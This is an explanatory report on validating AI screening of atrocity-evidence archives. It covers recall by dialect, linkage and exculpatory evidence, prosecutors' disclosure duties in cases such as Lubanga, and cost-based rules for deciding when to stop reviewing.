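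A program that reads only text misses every photograph and silent video that has no text. If 100 of the invented archive's 2,000 relevant items were such photographs, the program's recall could never exceed 95%. The reported recall may not reflect these misses, because people often leave such files out of the test as well. In the Tadamon videos, the killers didn't call one another by name, so even a perfect transcript would have given investigators little to search for.

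Sexual violence is even harder to screen for. A survivor may say only that guards "shamed" her, or that she can't talk about what happened at night. A model told to find reports of rape may miss both statements, and so may a classifier trained on the crimes investigators have labelled most often. Teo (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice*, advises organisations to examine existing gaps, including gender gaps, because AI could make them worse. *Biases in machine learning models and big data analytics* (2021) warns that models can give a distorted picture of the facts. Neither source measures how much of this evidence software misses.

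The IIIM has some of the tools it would need to find out which misses an average hides. Its staff use a checklist to look for blind spots and gaps in evidence at each stage of an analysis, and they have updated a guide to gender-related terminology. Investigators could add the guide's terms to screening instructions, and specialists could judge a separate sample of witness statements, though no sample can measure what survivors never told anyone.

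There is some evidence that misses don't have to be uneven. *QuOTeS* (2023) summarises simulations by Cormack and Grossman in which continuous active learning reached high recall on each part of a topic as well as on the whole. This makes sense if reviewers keep reading, since the software moves on to less obvious material once it runs out of easy items. But it may still miss badly garbled scans if it can't distinguish them from irrelevant items.

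### Items that never reach the classifier

Most reviews discard some items before the software scores anything. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators who suggest validating the AI tool but not the keyword filter that came before it.

Suppose date and keyword filters had removed another million items from the invented archive before the software screened the remaining two million. The guidelines from The Future Society/IEEE suggest reading 6,000 of the items that a keyword filter excludes, or 1,200 if the filter uses metadata such as dates, along with 400 of the items kept. If the 6,000 contained nothing relevant, the excluded million could still contain up to 500 relevant items at 95% confidence, and recall for the whole process could be as low as 72% instead of 90%. If a sample of 1,200 contained nothing relevant, up to 2,500 relevant items could have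 been excluded, and recall could be as low as 40%.

The guidelines don't require an estimate of end-to-end recall, because its margin of error would be wide, but they explain how to calculate one by adding up the estimated misses from each exclusion. In a 2021 antitrust case, *In re Diisocyanates*, the court required an estimate that covered both the search terms and the software.

Sampling works differently for different exclusions:

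- For keyword filters, staff can read a random sample of the excluded items, preferably in the original language, since a dialect spelling may be the reason for the exclusion.
- For date filters, the sample should concentrate on files whose dates are doubtful. A camera with the wrong clock setting can place a 2013 video in 2001, and copying a file can give it the date of the copy.
- For duplicates, staff can compare a sample of removed copies with the versions they kept. Software that removes near-identical pages may keep an unsigned draft and remove the signed order.
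- For unreadable files, staff first need a count by type. They can then try to open a random sample with other programs, or have someone look at the scan directly.

Even an exact duplicate can be evidence. If the same order turns up on drives from two intelligence branches, the second copy suggests that the second branch received it. Reviewers can skip the second copy, but the archive should record every place where the order was found.

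Some unreadable files will stay unreadable even after a technician works on them. Suppose an archive has 5,000 unreadable files, and a technician tries 300, opens 200 and finds four relevant items. At that rate, a similar effort on all 5,000 could recover about 67 relevant items. The number of relevant items in the files that won't open remains unknown, so the archive should report how many such files there are alongside recall.

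### From missed items to missed crimes

Incident-level recall is the share of crimes or incidents for which the review found at least one relevant item. An investigator may care more about this than about the share of items found.

If an incident left *k* relevant items, and the review finds each one independently with probability *r*, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − *r*)ᵏ:

| Relevant items the incident left | All missed at 90% recall | All missed at 80% recall | All missed at 45% recall |
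|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 55% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.03% | 5% |

The review is unlikely to completely miss a well-documented crime. Suppose 60 incidents left one item of evidence each, 30 left three and 10 left 20. At 80% recall, the review would miss about 12 of the 100 incidents altogether, and almost all of those would have left a single item.

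The table also shows why average recall for the whole archive is a poor guide to the risk of missing an incident entirely. At 90% recall, an incident with three items seems to have a one in 1,000 chance of being missed. If all three items are in the minority dialect, the chance is one in six.

Roitblat uses similar reasoning to argue that missed documents in lawsuits rarely contain anything new. He took nearly 12 million web pages on 64 topics and shuffled them 2,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, the first 18% of the pages included every topic. In *Is there something I'm missing?* (2020), an earlier study of a few thousand messages, the review had a recall of about 80%. One method missed 314 messages, which touched on 92 of 100 topics, but the messages it found covered those topics too.

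Both collections had many documents on each topic. Even the rarest of the 64 topics appeared on about 17 pages, so screening could miss some pages and still find others on the same topic. But if a killing left only one signed order, screening at 80% recall has a 20% chance of missing that order.

Roitblat also calculates that at 80% recall, there is a less than 3% chance that a single topic of a particular rarity will appear only among the missed documents. In an archive with 100 incidents that rare, two or three would probably appear only among the missed items. His analysis is about how often a topic occurs, and he says it doesn't consider how important the topic is.

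### When misses share a cause

The formula assumes that missing one item doesn't make the review more likely to miss the next. Shuffling web pages ensures this. In an archive, items about the same incident often come from the same phone, office or drive and share a dialect or handwriting, so whatever causes the review to miss one may cause it to miss them all.

Suppose every incident left three items. For 80% of incidents, the software finds each item with a probability of 95%. For the other 20%, the material is so poor that the probability is only 20%. Overall recall is 80%, but the software misses all three items in about 10% of incidents. If it had an independent 80% chance of finding each item, it would miss all three in only 0.8% of incidents. With ten items per incident, it would miss all of them about 2% of the time in this example, but almost never if errors were independent.

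As with a second reader, a second program helps less if it fails on the same material. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested eleven speech recognition systems, and each failed on 50% to 75% of the Emirati Arabic clips. Of 326 clips overall, only 23 were hard for exactly one system. A second program may help more with scans, since Gardella and colleagues saw signs that older OCR programs and those built on language models fail in different places, though they say this needs more testing.

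To look for shared causes, staff can record the source, format and language of every missed item in the validation sample. Four misses from four different drives may be chance, but four from one drive would be a good reason to read more of that drive.

They can also estimate incident-level recall directly. They would need a list of incidents from outside the screening process, such as one from a UN inquiry or a survivors' association, and would have to confirm, without relying on the software, that the archive holds something on each. Then they could count the incidents for which the software flagged at least one relevant item. If it did so for every incident in a random sample of 59, they could say with 95% confidence that incident-level recall for the list is at least 95%. The figure would probably be too high for the archive as a whole, because incidents on such a list tend to be better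 documented.

### Evidence about commanders

One relevant item may be enough to show that a crime happened, but it is rarely enough to show who was responsible. Prosecutors distinguish evidence of the crime itself, such as a video of a killing, from linkage evidence, which connects the crime to a particular person. For a commander who was never at the scene, linkage evidence might be an order, a duty roster, a payroll or an intercepted call.

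Evidence of who was responsible for an attack is often scarcer than evidence of the damage. Many people may film the damage from an air strike, but only a few official papers show who ordered it, and outsiders can seldom get those papers while the government responsible is in power. The IIIM has paused work on its case file about attacks in 2017, partly because it needs access to government archives and to witnesses inside Syria.

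Suppose only 50 of the invented archive's 2,000 relevant items are linkage evidence:

| | Relevant | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of crimes | 1,950 | 1,780 | 91% |
| Linkage evidence | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All relevant items | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |

The review could miss all 50 linkage items and still reach 90% overall by finding 20 more of the others. Recall may be lower for linkage evidence because it tends to be dull and often depends on names. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, for example, Deepgram's speech recognition system transcribed 81% of names correctly, compared with 91% of other words.

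Weighted recall accounts for importance. Staff give each relevant item a weight, then divide the total weight of the relevant items found by the total weight of all relevant items. If a linkage item counts 10 times as much as any other, recall in this example falls from 90% to 81%. If it counts 20 times as much, recall is 74%.

These weights are a matter of judgment, and anyone who chose them after seeing the results could get nearly any figure. Investigators should therefore set them in advance and also publish the unweighted figures for each group. The weights also can't fully reflect an item's value, because that depends on what else the review has found. The first video that shows a killer's face may be worth more than the next ten together. For this reason, the guidelines from The Future Society/IEEE, like Gilbert's order, call for people to look at the missed documents themselves and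 judge how important and unique they are. Missing even a few important, unique documents may justify dropping a filter.

Random sampling is of little use for a group this small. To certify 90% recall for the 50 linkage items, staff would have to judge random items until they had found 19 of the 50, which would take about 750,000 judgments. It is more practical to take linkage documents that prosecutors have used in earlier cases, keep them out of the software's training data, and check how high the software ranks them. Low rankings would be a clear warning, though high ones would prove little because these documents, like other known items, are probably easier to find than average. Staff can also sample heavily from the files most likely to contain linkage evidence, such as an intelligence branch's correspondence and personnel records. Evidence that helps the accused can be similarly rare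 and hard to find.

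## Does screening for guilt miss evidence of innocence?

Training software to find evidence of a crime may also train it to pass over evidence that the suspect is innocent. For example, a hospital record showing that a commander was in surgery on the day of a massacre probably won't mention the massacre. Exculpatory evidence, meaning evidence that helps the accused, also includes anything that weakens a prosecution witness, such as an earlier statement that contradicts his testimony. Missing such evidence could help convict an innocent person, and the law requires prosecutors to look for it and hand it over.

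### What prosecutors owe the defence

Article 54 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, requires the court's prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. Under Article 67(2), the prosecutor must disclose evidence in the office's possession or control if he or she believes it tends to show innocence or mitigate guilt, or may affect the credibility of prosecution evidence. If it is unclear whether this duty applies, the judges decide. Rule 77 of the court's procedural rules goes further and lets the defence inspect items material to preparing its case.

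The word "believes" is awkward for screened archives, because nobody has beliefs about a document nobody has read. Read literally, the word would reward prosecutors for not looking. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, which tried the organisers of the 1994 genocide, had a similar rule limited to what prosecutors actually knew, but its appeals judges refused to read it literally. The tribunal's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Regarding the Role of the Prosecutor's Electronic Disclosure* (2006) holds that prosecutors must actively review the material they possess for exculpatory evidence. A huge collection may delay disclosure but doesn't excuse them from the review.

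Failing to disclose evidence that may help the defence can stop a trial. In June 2008, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) halted the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, ten days before he was due to be tried for using child soldiers. The ICC's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008) explains that prosecutors held 207 items they couldn't show the defence. About 95 were potentially exculpatory, and the other 112 were material to preparing the defence. The prosecutors had promised confidentiality to the UN and other providers, who wouldn't let even the judges see most of the documents. The Rome Statute allows such promises only for material meant to lead to new evidence, but the prosecutors had made them routinely. The judges concluded that a fair trial had become impossible.

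That October, the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) upheld the halt. By then the providers had agreed to let the judges see everything. The trial opened in January 2009, and the court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

Screening creates a harder problem because software can rank an exculpatory item too low for anyone to read, and then no one knows there is anything to dispute. In Lubanga, the prosecutors had read the documents and could count them, so the defence and the judges knew that something was missing.

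American law imposes a similar duty, named after John Brady, who received a death sentence for murder after prosecutors hid another man's confession. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that this had denied him due process. Prosecutors must now disclose material evidence that favours the accused or undermines a witness, including evidence known only to the police. Even an accidental failure to disclose can violate the rule.

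*AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts haven't settled whether the Brady rule covers a document that prosecutors possess but have never seen and have no reason to suspect exists. Prosecutors' duty to learn what the police know supports covering it, but another line of cases excuses police who negligently lose or fail to test evidence that might have helped the accused, as long as they acted in good faith. The article argues that prosecutors should be liable whether or not they knew about the document, since they would otherwise have little reason to set up their software to find such evidence. It also cites a study of 386 court rulings that classed 42% of Brady violations as unintentional, which suggests that bad faith is only part of the problem.

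### Four ways to miss exculpatory evidence

Hartline and his colleagues, three computer scientists and a law professor, simulated a review by continuous active learning, using invented documents. Each document is a point on a plane, and documents with similar features, such as names, dates or keywords, are close together. A typical collection has 500 incriminating points, 100 exculpatory ones and 1,000 irrelevant ones, scattered around different centres.

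In the basic version, the software draws the straight line that best separates the points reviewers have labelled positive from those labelled negative. It then shows reviewers the unread points furthest on the positive side. The review ends after several rounds with no new positives.

| Risk | One combined search | Separate searches for guilt and innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers don't label exculpatory items as positive | Exculpatory group not found | Avoided, because one search targets exculpatory items |
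| Exculpatory items are too rare to appear in the first batch | Exculpatory group not found | Found soon after the first ones turn up by chance |
| No single line separates both groups from irrelevant items | Exculpatory items found late, after much irrelevant reading | Both groups found about equally well |
| Exculpatory items are too varied for one line to capture | Not reported for the basic software | Not all found without much irrelevant reading |

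The labelling failure occurred even in the easiest collection, where one line could separate everything useful from everything irrelevant. Once reviewers labelled both incriminating and exculpatory evidence as positive, the same software found both, though the smaller exculpatory group took longer. An analyst in a real archive could accidentally cause this failure. If she is looking for evidence that a commander ordered killings, she may reasonably mark his hospital record "not relevant", and the software will then rank similar records lower.

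To test how the searches handle rare evidence, the researchers put only ten exculpatory points in a collection of 1,600. A random first batch of 50 would contain none of them 73% of the time. With only incriminating examples to learn from, the combined search kept returning similar points and never reached the ten exculpatory ones. A separate search had no incriminating examples to follow, so it continued until it found an exculpatory point by chance, then quickly found the others.

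That solution works less well in a large archive. If 20 of two million items were exculpatory, people reading at random would have to read about 95,000 on average to find the first. They would need a better starting point, such as a keyword search, a document from an earlier case or a written description for a language model.

In the third collection, the incriminating points lay above the irrelevant ones, and the exculpatory points lay to the left of them. A single line could separate either group from the irrelevant points, but could not cleanly separate both. The combined search found all the incriminating points well before the exculpatory ones, so reviewers who stopped when they no longer found positives would have missed most of the evidence of innocence. Separate searches did better because each had its own line and stopping point.

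Even separate searches failed when the exculpatory points formed three groups on different sides of the irrelevant ones. Real criminal cases may follow this pattern. Messages among conspirators often share names, dates and places, but an alibi, a threat that forced the accused to act and a witness's grudge may have nothing in common.

Two more flexible methods did better. Multicalibration divides the collection into groups and estimates the share of positives in each, which lets it combine several dividing lines. It found the scattered exculpatory points but required reading more irrelevant material. A support vector machine maps the points into more dimensions, where a straight cut may separate the positives from the rest. In combined searches of the two difficult collections, it did about as well as the basic software had done in the easiest one.

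#### Recommendations and limits

Hartline and colleagues recommend that prosecutors run separate searches for incriminating and exculpatory evidence, and that their offices buy flexible software. American prosecutors may lack permission to search seized files outside a warrant. In that case, Hartline and colleagues recommend that reviewers sorting those files at least be allowed to label any exculpatory items they come across as positive. They also suggest that prosecutors tell the defence whether they ran both searches and how they labelled exculpatory items.

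The researchers used no real case data or commercial tools, and they don't estimate how often these failures happen. They expect the labelling and rarity problems to persist in most reviews of this kind. They are less sure about the other two, because modern software may be able to separate the documents in a given case, which would limit the benefit of separate searches.

They argue that their recommendations take so little work that archives can adopt them without waiting for better evidence. That is clearly true of labelling, which takes one click on an item someone has already read. A second search takes more work. Real reviewers may also find it harder than the simulated reviewers, who recognised every exculpatory document at once, since the barristers in the Irish lawsuit often disagreed about what was relevant at all. An archive with 54 regular staff would have to take the hours from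 other work. The second search would still be worth doing unless the archive never expected its evidence to reach a trial.

The simulations also leave out exculpatory evidence that closely resembles incriminating evidence, because a search for guilt should find it anyway. Atrocity archives probably hold a lot of this evidence. A duty roster showing that a commander was away looks much like one showing that he was present, and a witness's statement that contradicts his testimony will still describe the same prison. Software may rank both documents near the top, but the analyst still has to notice that they help the accused.

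The simulations don't cover language models. The article predicts that these will supplement continuous active learning, not replace it, but in LinkedIn's 2026 review one already made the final decision on each document. The labelling problem would then arise from the model's instructions instead. A model told to find documents that "order, report or record" killings would be following its instructions correctly if it rejected the hospital record.

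### Measuring recall for evidence of innocence

Overall recall can be high even when a review finds no exculpatory evidence. In the simulated collection with ten exculpatory documents, a review that found all 500 incriminating documents and none of the exculpatory ones would have a recall of 98%. If the people judging the validation sample looked only for evidence of guilt, they would mark any exculpatory document in it as irrelevant, and recall would appear to be 100%.

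The improvement that takes the least extra work is to ask validators whether each sampled item could help to prove the crime and whether it could help someone accused of it. If the invented archive of two million items contained 200 exculpatory ones, the random sample of about 29,000 items used to certify 90% recall overall would include about three of them. Three is too few to certify recall for exculpatory evidence, but if the review missed all three, that recall is almost certainly below 90%, because a review with 90% recall would miss all three only once in 1,000 times.

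To certify 90% recall for the 200 exculpatory items alone, people would have to judge about 260,000 random items, which would take 4,300 hours at one minute each. Few institutions could do this for every case. They could still check where the software ranks documents from past trials, as with linkage evidence. They should also check how analysts labelled any exculpatory documents already found, since that would directly expose the labelling failure.

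Recall has to count every exculpatory item, not just one for each fact or incident. The prosecutors in Lubanga suggested that documents they had already disclosed contained much the same information as those they were withholding. The judges had grave reservations about this and wrote that "the right of the accused is to both items". Gilbert's test for civil cases is whether a review missed many *non-duplicative* documents, so it would be too lenient here.

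### Who decides what helps the accused?

Analysts can't search for evidence that supports a defence they haven't thought of. Hartline and colleagues note that even honest prosecutors may violate Brady because they don't understand the defence's theory well enough to recognise what would support it. Bodies such as the IIIM often screen their archives before there is a suspect or a defence lawyer.

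A search for evidence of innocence can still start from defences that recur. In the *Lubanga* case, prosecutors listed the kinds of withheld evidence that could in principle affect the verdict. These included signs that Lubanga had a mental condition, was intoxicated, acted under duress or in self-defence, had too little command over those who committed the crimes, or had tried to demobilise child soldiers. The list also included evidence that foreign governments controlled his militia. Investigators could turn a list like this into screening instructions on the first day. Searching for signs of too little command would be particularly useful in cases against senior officials.

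Such a list won't settle every question, because the two sides disagreed even about documents that the prosecutors had read. The prosecutors thought that evidence of children joining voluntarily, or of their parents sending them, could not affect guilt, while the defence considered it exculpatory. The prosecutors also argued that none of the withheld evidence would change the outcome, but the judges replied that this was not for the prosecutors to decide. Prosecutors must disclose any item they believe tends to show innocence or, if in doubt, put it before the court.

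This is a reason to start screening with a broad definition of evidence that helps the defence, and to repeat the search later. Investigators can search for evidence against a witness's credibility only once they know who the witnesses are. When the defence reveals its case, investigators should screen again, because a name or date that meant nothing before may now support an alibi. But the accused may not want to reveal the case early. Lubanga's lawyers asked the judges to confirm that the defence didn't have to.

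### Letting the defence search

A defence lawyer who can search the archive doesn't have to explain the defence to anyone first, and she has a strong incentive to keep looking. Prosecutors at the Rwanda tribunal gave defence teams a searchable database of more than 34,000 documents. They thought this access could replace their own review, and argued that searching the database again themselves would duplicate work.

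The appeals judges disagreed. They compared the database to a key to a storage closet full of paper, and held that a search engine "cannot serve as a surrogate for the Prosecution's individualized consideration" of the material. One defendant had complained that redactions made relevant documents hard to find. The judges suggested that prosecutors keep a separate file of exculpatory documents or tell the defence about them in writing. A later ruling in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work, likewise says that indexes and written notices help make such a collection reasonably accessible.

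According to Hartline and colleagues, most American courts that have considered the question let prosecutors satisfy Brady by handing over everything in searchable form, partly because the defence can search it just as well. A minority require prosecutors to point out what is exculpatory. The majority's reasoning is weaker if prosecutors have better software than the defence, and weaker still if nobody on the defence team reads Syrian military Arabic.

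Elsewhere, the defence may get no access to the wider collection. In a case about the collapse of the Icelandic bank Kaupþing, investigators used the e-discovery program Clearwell to select about 776,000 documents by keyword, then searched and read within these to build the investigation file. The prosecutor refused to give the four accused business executives access to the 776,000 documents, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019). The executives asked for at least a list of the documents in that set that matched 15 search terms of their own. An Icelandic court refused because the list didn't exist and the law didn't oblige prosecutors to create one, although the software could presumably have produced it quickly.

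The European court found no violation over the denied access, though it did find one over a judge's impartiality. It accepted that prosecutors had to reduce such a mass of data. But according to ECHRCaseLaw, a case-law site, the court thought the defence should in principle have a chance to take part in that reduction. A list of hits for 15 search terms seems a modest way to take part.

Search access is therefore useful alongside the prosecutor's own search but can't adequately replace it. The defence could run its own continuous active learning review, labelling as positive whatever helps its client. This would avoid the labelling failure in the simulations, but exculpatory evidence would still be rare. The archive would have to hide the defence's queries and labels from prosecutors, because these would reveal the defence's plans. The archive would also have to search for exculpatory evidence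 itself in the years before a defence team exists.

This is more urgent when evidence is handed over to a prosecutor. If the IIIM sends a German prosecutor only incriminating documents, a duty to disclose what the prosecutor possesses might not cover the exculpatory ones. The *Lubanga* decision cites a broader principle from a 1981 European human rights case, under which authorities must also disclose material helpful to the defence "to which they could gain access". Under that principle, the prosecutor should at least ask the IIIM to search separately for exculpatory material.

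### Witness safety and confidential sources

Opening an archive to defence searches could endanger people. Even if the archive redacts every document, a search result for a neighbour's name may reveal that he spoke to investigators. Someone could pass that on to the accused's former colleagues.

The archive can reduce the risk to witnesses by leaving protected statements out of the index that the defence searches. The Rwanda tribunal's database excluded confidential material, and its prosecutors said they would keep reviewing that material themselves. The prosecutors' own search then matters more, because nobody else will look at those statements. They should probably sample that part of the archive more heavily for exculpatory items.

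European human rights law lets prosecutors withhold evidence to protect vulnerable witnesses, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards for the defence. The *Lubanga* judges added that prosecutors who want to withhold exculpatory evidence must show the judges the complete original, not a summary. The judges can then decide whether a redacted version would be enough, or whether the trial can be fair without the item.

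Another objection is that confidential sources may stop providing material if a court can pass it on. Lubanga's prosecutors said they could not have begun their investigation without the UN's confidential documents. The appeals judges held that the court must respect a confidentiality agreement and can't order disclosure without the provider's consent, but that the trial judges must be able to see the material. If the trial can't be fair without disclosure, the trial judges can halt the case.

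An archive can avoid some of these conflicts by asking, when it accepts a hard drive, whether the provider will let judges see the contents and on what terms the defence may receive them. In the Lubanga case, the providers agreed to let judges see their material only after the case had stopped. Negotiating later may be impossible if the organisation has closed or the person who supplied the drive has disappeared.

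Judicial review still depends on someone finding the exculpatory items first. Judges could reasonably read the 207 items in the *Lubanga* case, but they can't read two million to check whether the software has missed an exculpatory hospital record.

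## How many misses are tolerable?

An archive should keep reading as long as the evidence it expects to find is worth more than whatever else its staff could do with the time. When to stop therefore depends on how much a missed item matters, so no single recall figure makes the screening of atrocity evidence adequate. An archive could instead set a firmer standard by allowing no misses when the crime is grave, requiring results at least as good as human review, or raising the recall target with the gravity of the crime. Each of these standards has some merit, but none works well alone.

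### Refusing to name a number

Announcing that a review may miss 10% of the evidence can sound like saying that some murders don't matter. Every family has its own claim to an investigation, and a high average doesn't help a family whose only evidence is in the discard set. A published tolerance can also become a target, as finding 75% or 80% of the relevant material has in civil cases. Analysts might stop after finding 90% of the evidence when another week would have found much more.

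Nobody can meet a standard of zero misses, because even people who read everything overlook some relevant items. Refusing to state a tolerable number doesn't reduce the misses and mostly makes them easier to deny.

An archive can accept in advance that it will miss some items without accepting a specific gap once someone has found it. For example, if staff have traced several misses to one hard drive, a recall of 90% doesn't justify leaving the rest of that drive unread.

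### Matching human review

If software must do at least as well as the people it replaces, the fair comparison is with what analysts would really have done with the hours they spend reading flagged items, with both tested on the same sample. Nobody was going to read all two million items in the invented archive. People read the 40,000 flagged items in about 667 hours, at one minute each. If they had spent those hours reading items at random, they would have found about 40 of the 2,000 relevant ones, a recall of 2%. Almost any software would beat that, but keyword searches would also do better than random reading.

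Software can also find more relevant items overall than an analyst's searches and still leave some people worse off. Suppose the searches find 70% of relevant items in every language, while the software finds 90% overall but only 45% in a minority dialect. If the archive switched entirely to the software, it would miss more of the evidence in that dialect. It could avoid this by using the software for the main language and keeping the analyst's searches for the dialect.

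Matching human review is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it isn't enough for deciding when to stop reading. Software that is slightly better than people meets that minimum even if a little more reading would find a lot more evidence.

### When is an item worth reading?

A standard that minimises expected harm within a budget does say when to stop. Staff should read an item when:

- probability that it is relevant × loss from missing it > cost of reading it

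The loss from missing a relevant item and the work of reading an item can both be measured in staff time. The loss is the longest time the institution would spend to find one more relevant item. If it would spend ten hours, and reading an item takes a minute, staff should read any item with more than a 1 in 600 chance of being relevant.

Here is the invented archive again, with its discards split by score as in the earlier sampling example:

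| Group | Items | Relevant | Time to read them all | Time per relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,000 | 1,800 | 667 hours | 22 minutes |
| Highest-scoring discards | 60,000 | 190 | 1,000 hours | 5 hours |
| Remaining discards | 1,900,000 | 10 | 31,667 hours | 3,167 hours |

An institution willing to spend ten hours per relevant item would read the first 100,000 items and reach a recall of 99.5%. To justify reading the rest, it would have to value one more relevant item at nearly two years of someone's work.

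A signed order that convicts a commander might be worth two years of work, but nobody knows beforehand which of the ten remaining items, if any, is such an order. If the institution treats every miss as a nearly unlimited loss, under the rule it must read practically everything. At a minute each, two million items would take about 33,000 hours, or 19 working years. Real archives can be larger. UNITAD, the former UN team in Iraq, had a digitisation project covering over 20 million pages, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. Reading 20 million pages at the same rate would take 190 working years.

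Those years of reading would leave less time for other cases. Suppose three investigations each have an archive like the invented one and share 5,000 hours of reading. If staff read the flagged items and the highest-scoring discards in all three, they find 5,970 of the 6,000 relevant items. If they spend all 5,000 hours on one investigation, they find about 1,991 there and nothing in the other two. An institution that chose to read the low-scoring discards in one case over the highest-scoring discards in another would have to believe that a miss in the first case matters 600 times as much as a miss in the second.

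#### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule depends on knowing the probabilities, but the software's scores may be badly wrong for garbled scans or unfamiliar dialects. Random samples can correct these errors. In the earlier dialect example, sampling would show that time is much better spent reading discards in the dialect than in the main language.

The rule also doesn't distinguish between victims. If a handwritten page takes ten minutes to read and a typed page takes one, the rule favours typed pages, which puts the victims of a prison whose guards kept handwritten registers at a disadvantage. The institution can compensate by assigning a greater loss to misses from that prison, but it then has to decide how much greater. It also has to allow for duplication.

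Finally, an archive's managers have to work within their budget, but the governments that fund it can change the amount. The IIIM estimated that it was $7.5 million short for 2026, including $3.5 million for a possible continuing presence in Syria. An archive can make a better case for money by showing funders that another 1,000 hours would find about 190 more relevant items than by saying only that it is overworked.

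### Higher recall for graver crimes

It makes more sense to let the gravity of a crime determine how long staff will search for each further item, and to report the resulting recall, than to set recall targets such as 80% for looting and 95% for a massacre. The cost rule partly supports higher targets for graver crimes, because each miss does more harm. But a recall target doesn't account for how hard the remaining items are to find. In the table, raising recall from 90% to 99.5% takes 1,000 hours. If the same 200 misses were scattered evenly through the discard set, finding 190 of them would take about 31,000 hours.

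Gravity is also of little use for ranking cases in an archive where nearly every case concerns torture or killing. Ranking them by number of deaths would put small communities last, even if the attackers had killed most of their members. It is probably better to rank cases by how much one more item could add to them. A prosecutor who has 200 videos of a massacre but no evidence of who ordered it needs that evidence much more than another video.

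### What false positives cost

In the invented archive, people spend 637 hours reviewing flagged items that turn out to be irrelevant, more than a third of a working year. An irrelevant item there may be a video of a different killing, whereas in a lawsuit it would usually be a dull email.

Forgione and Mahadinah (2026), in *Memorializing IHL violations in the age of AI*, warn that sustained exposure to first-hand accounts of violations may cause vicarious trauma, which is psychological harm from other people's suffering. They expect AI to reduce this risk by taking over some of the analysis. Software that flags too much could increase it. The IIIM has been writing internal guidance on preventing vicarious trauma among its staff. The cost rule should count a minute of footage of violations more heavily than a minute of paperwork, though nobody knows exactly how much more.

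False positives also delay arrests. A team of five could read the flagged items in about four weeks and the 60,000 most promising discards in another six, but the whole archive would take them nearly four years. Witnesses could die or move away in that time, and suspects could disappear.

An archive can avoid much of this delay by handing over what it has found and then reading further down the ranking. A prosecutor may be able to get an arrest warrant with the first fifty good items. The search for exculpatory evidence can't be put off in the same way, because an innocent person may be in custody until it is finished.

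### Can a later search undo a miss?

Deferring an item is a smaller loss than deleting it, because a deferred item can still be found and used later. Article 29 of the Rome Statute sets no time limit for prosecuting crimes within the ICC's jurisdiction, and Forgione and Mahadinah point out that preserved records can help convict war criminals decades later. An archive that keeps everything can also search it again with better software. This takes mostly computing time until people start reading the results.

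The cost rule can account for the chance of finding an item later. Suppose an institution would spend up to ten hours to find a relevant item, and finding one among the most promising discards takes five. If it is about to delete those discards, it should read them first. If it is keeping them, and a later search has a 60% chance of finding each relevant item while it is still just as useful, the expected loss from waiting is equivalent to four hours (40% of ten). That is less than the five hours needed to find an item now, so the institution can leave the discards for later.

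A 60% chance may be optimistic, though. A document found in 2040 may need a witness to explain it, and by then the witness may have died or forgotten. The court may also have acquitted the suspect by then. At the ICC, new evidence can reopen a conviction but not a final acquittal, so an order found after a final acquittal can't be used to retry the person for the same conduct. Late evidence of innocence can still free someone, but only after they have spent years in prison.

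Institutions can also close. UNITAD began work in 2018 and had to stop in September 2024, after Iraq said it no longer needed the team. DW's *After IS, justice for Yazidis?* reports that UNITAD's head, Christian Ritscher, warned that the team couldn't finish by then. The New Arab's *Could the Islamic State evade justice for the Yazidi genocide?* reports that three months before the closure, survivors' networks and human rights lawyers feared losing access to millions of pieces of evidence. Even if every file survives, a later search may be impractical once the people who knew the collection have left.

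Suspects may go free in the meantime. Nadia's Initiative's *Statement from Yazidi Civil Society on the 10th Anniversary* asks Iraq to exclude Islamic State members from any amnesty, and asks for an international court or committee to continue UNITAD's work. Genocide has no time limit at the ICC, but most suspects don't face that charge, and national law may set time limits for lesser ones. According to The National (2026), European and Iraqi courts have tried hundreds of Islamic State members for terrorism offences, but genocide convictions are rare.

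An archive should count on a later search only if that search has a date, a budget and someone responsible for it. Otherwise, staff should treat deferring an item as almost the same as discarding it for good.

### What the duty to investigate requires

Human rights law doesn't set a recall figure either. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, requires states to investigate suspicious deaths effectively. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025) calls this an obligation "of means", not of result. Authorities must take whatever reasonable steps they can to secure evidence, but families have no right to a conviction, and an investigation that finds little hasn't necessarily failed. The court also says no checklist could cover every situation, which presumably rules out a universal recall threshold.

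The duty is still demanding, because ignoring an obvious line of inquiry can undermine the whole investigation. In *Benzer and Others v. Turkey* (2013), the court faulted the authorities for not investigating a flight log that could have helped identify who bombed civilian villages. Screening software may rank routine linkage documents like this one too low. In contract killings, investigators must also look for whoever ordered the murder, which is a good legal reason to search harder for evidence about commanders than for further proof of the crime.

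These cases concern human decisions, so applying them to screening software takes some interpretation. Following up a cluster of misses found in a validation sample looks like an obvious line of inquiry, while reviewing a random two-minute video with a tiny chance of being relevant does not.

The court applies the duty realistically in armed conflict, where danger may force investigators to delay or to use weaker methods. That excuse is weaker for staff reading documents in a safe office. Delay can also breach the duty, and the guide warns that an investigation may become impossible to complete as time passes. A state that read everything before acting could therefore breach the duty by acting too late.

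Later searches also matter legally, because the authorities must take further steps if credible new evidence could identify a killer, sometimes decades after the crime. They may consider the chances of a successful prosecution, and the new investigation can be narrower than the original would have been.

The convention binds Ukraine but not Syria or the IIIM. A UN archive can treat it as a guide to what a serious effort involves, though European prosecutors who use the archive have duties of their own.

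### What survivors have asked for

In the IIIM's consultations, survivors and civil society groups insisted that perpetrators be held accountable. They wanted this work to be comprehensive and to respond to the different harms communities had suffered. They also stressed the urgency of saving evidence that might deteriorate, and the need to protect witnesses' safety and privacy. These wishes can conflict, because reading more widely helps communities whose evidence is hard to find but takes longer and exposes private material to more people.

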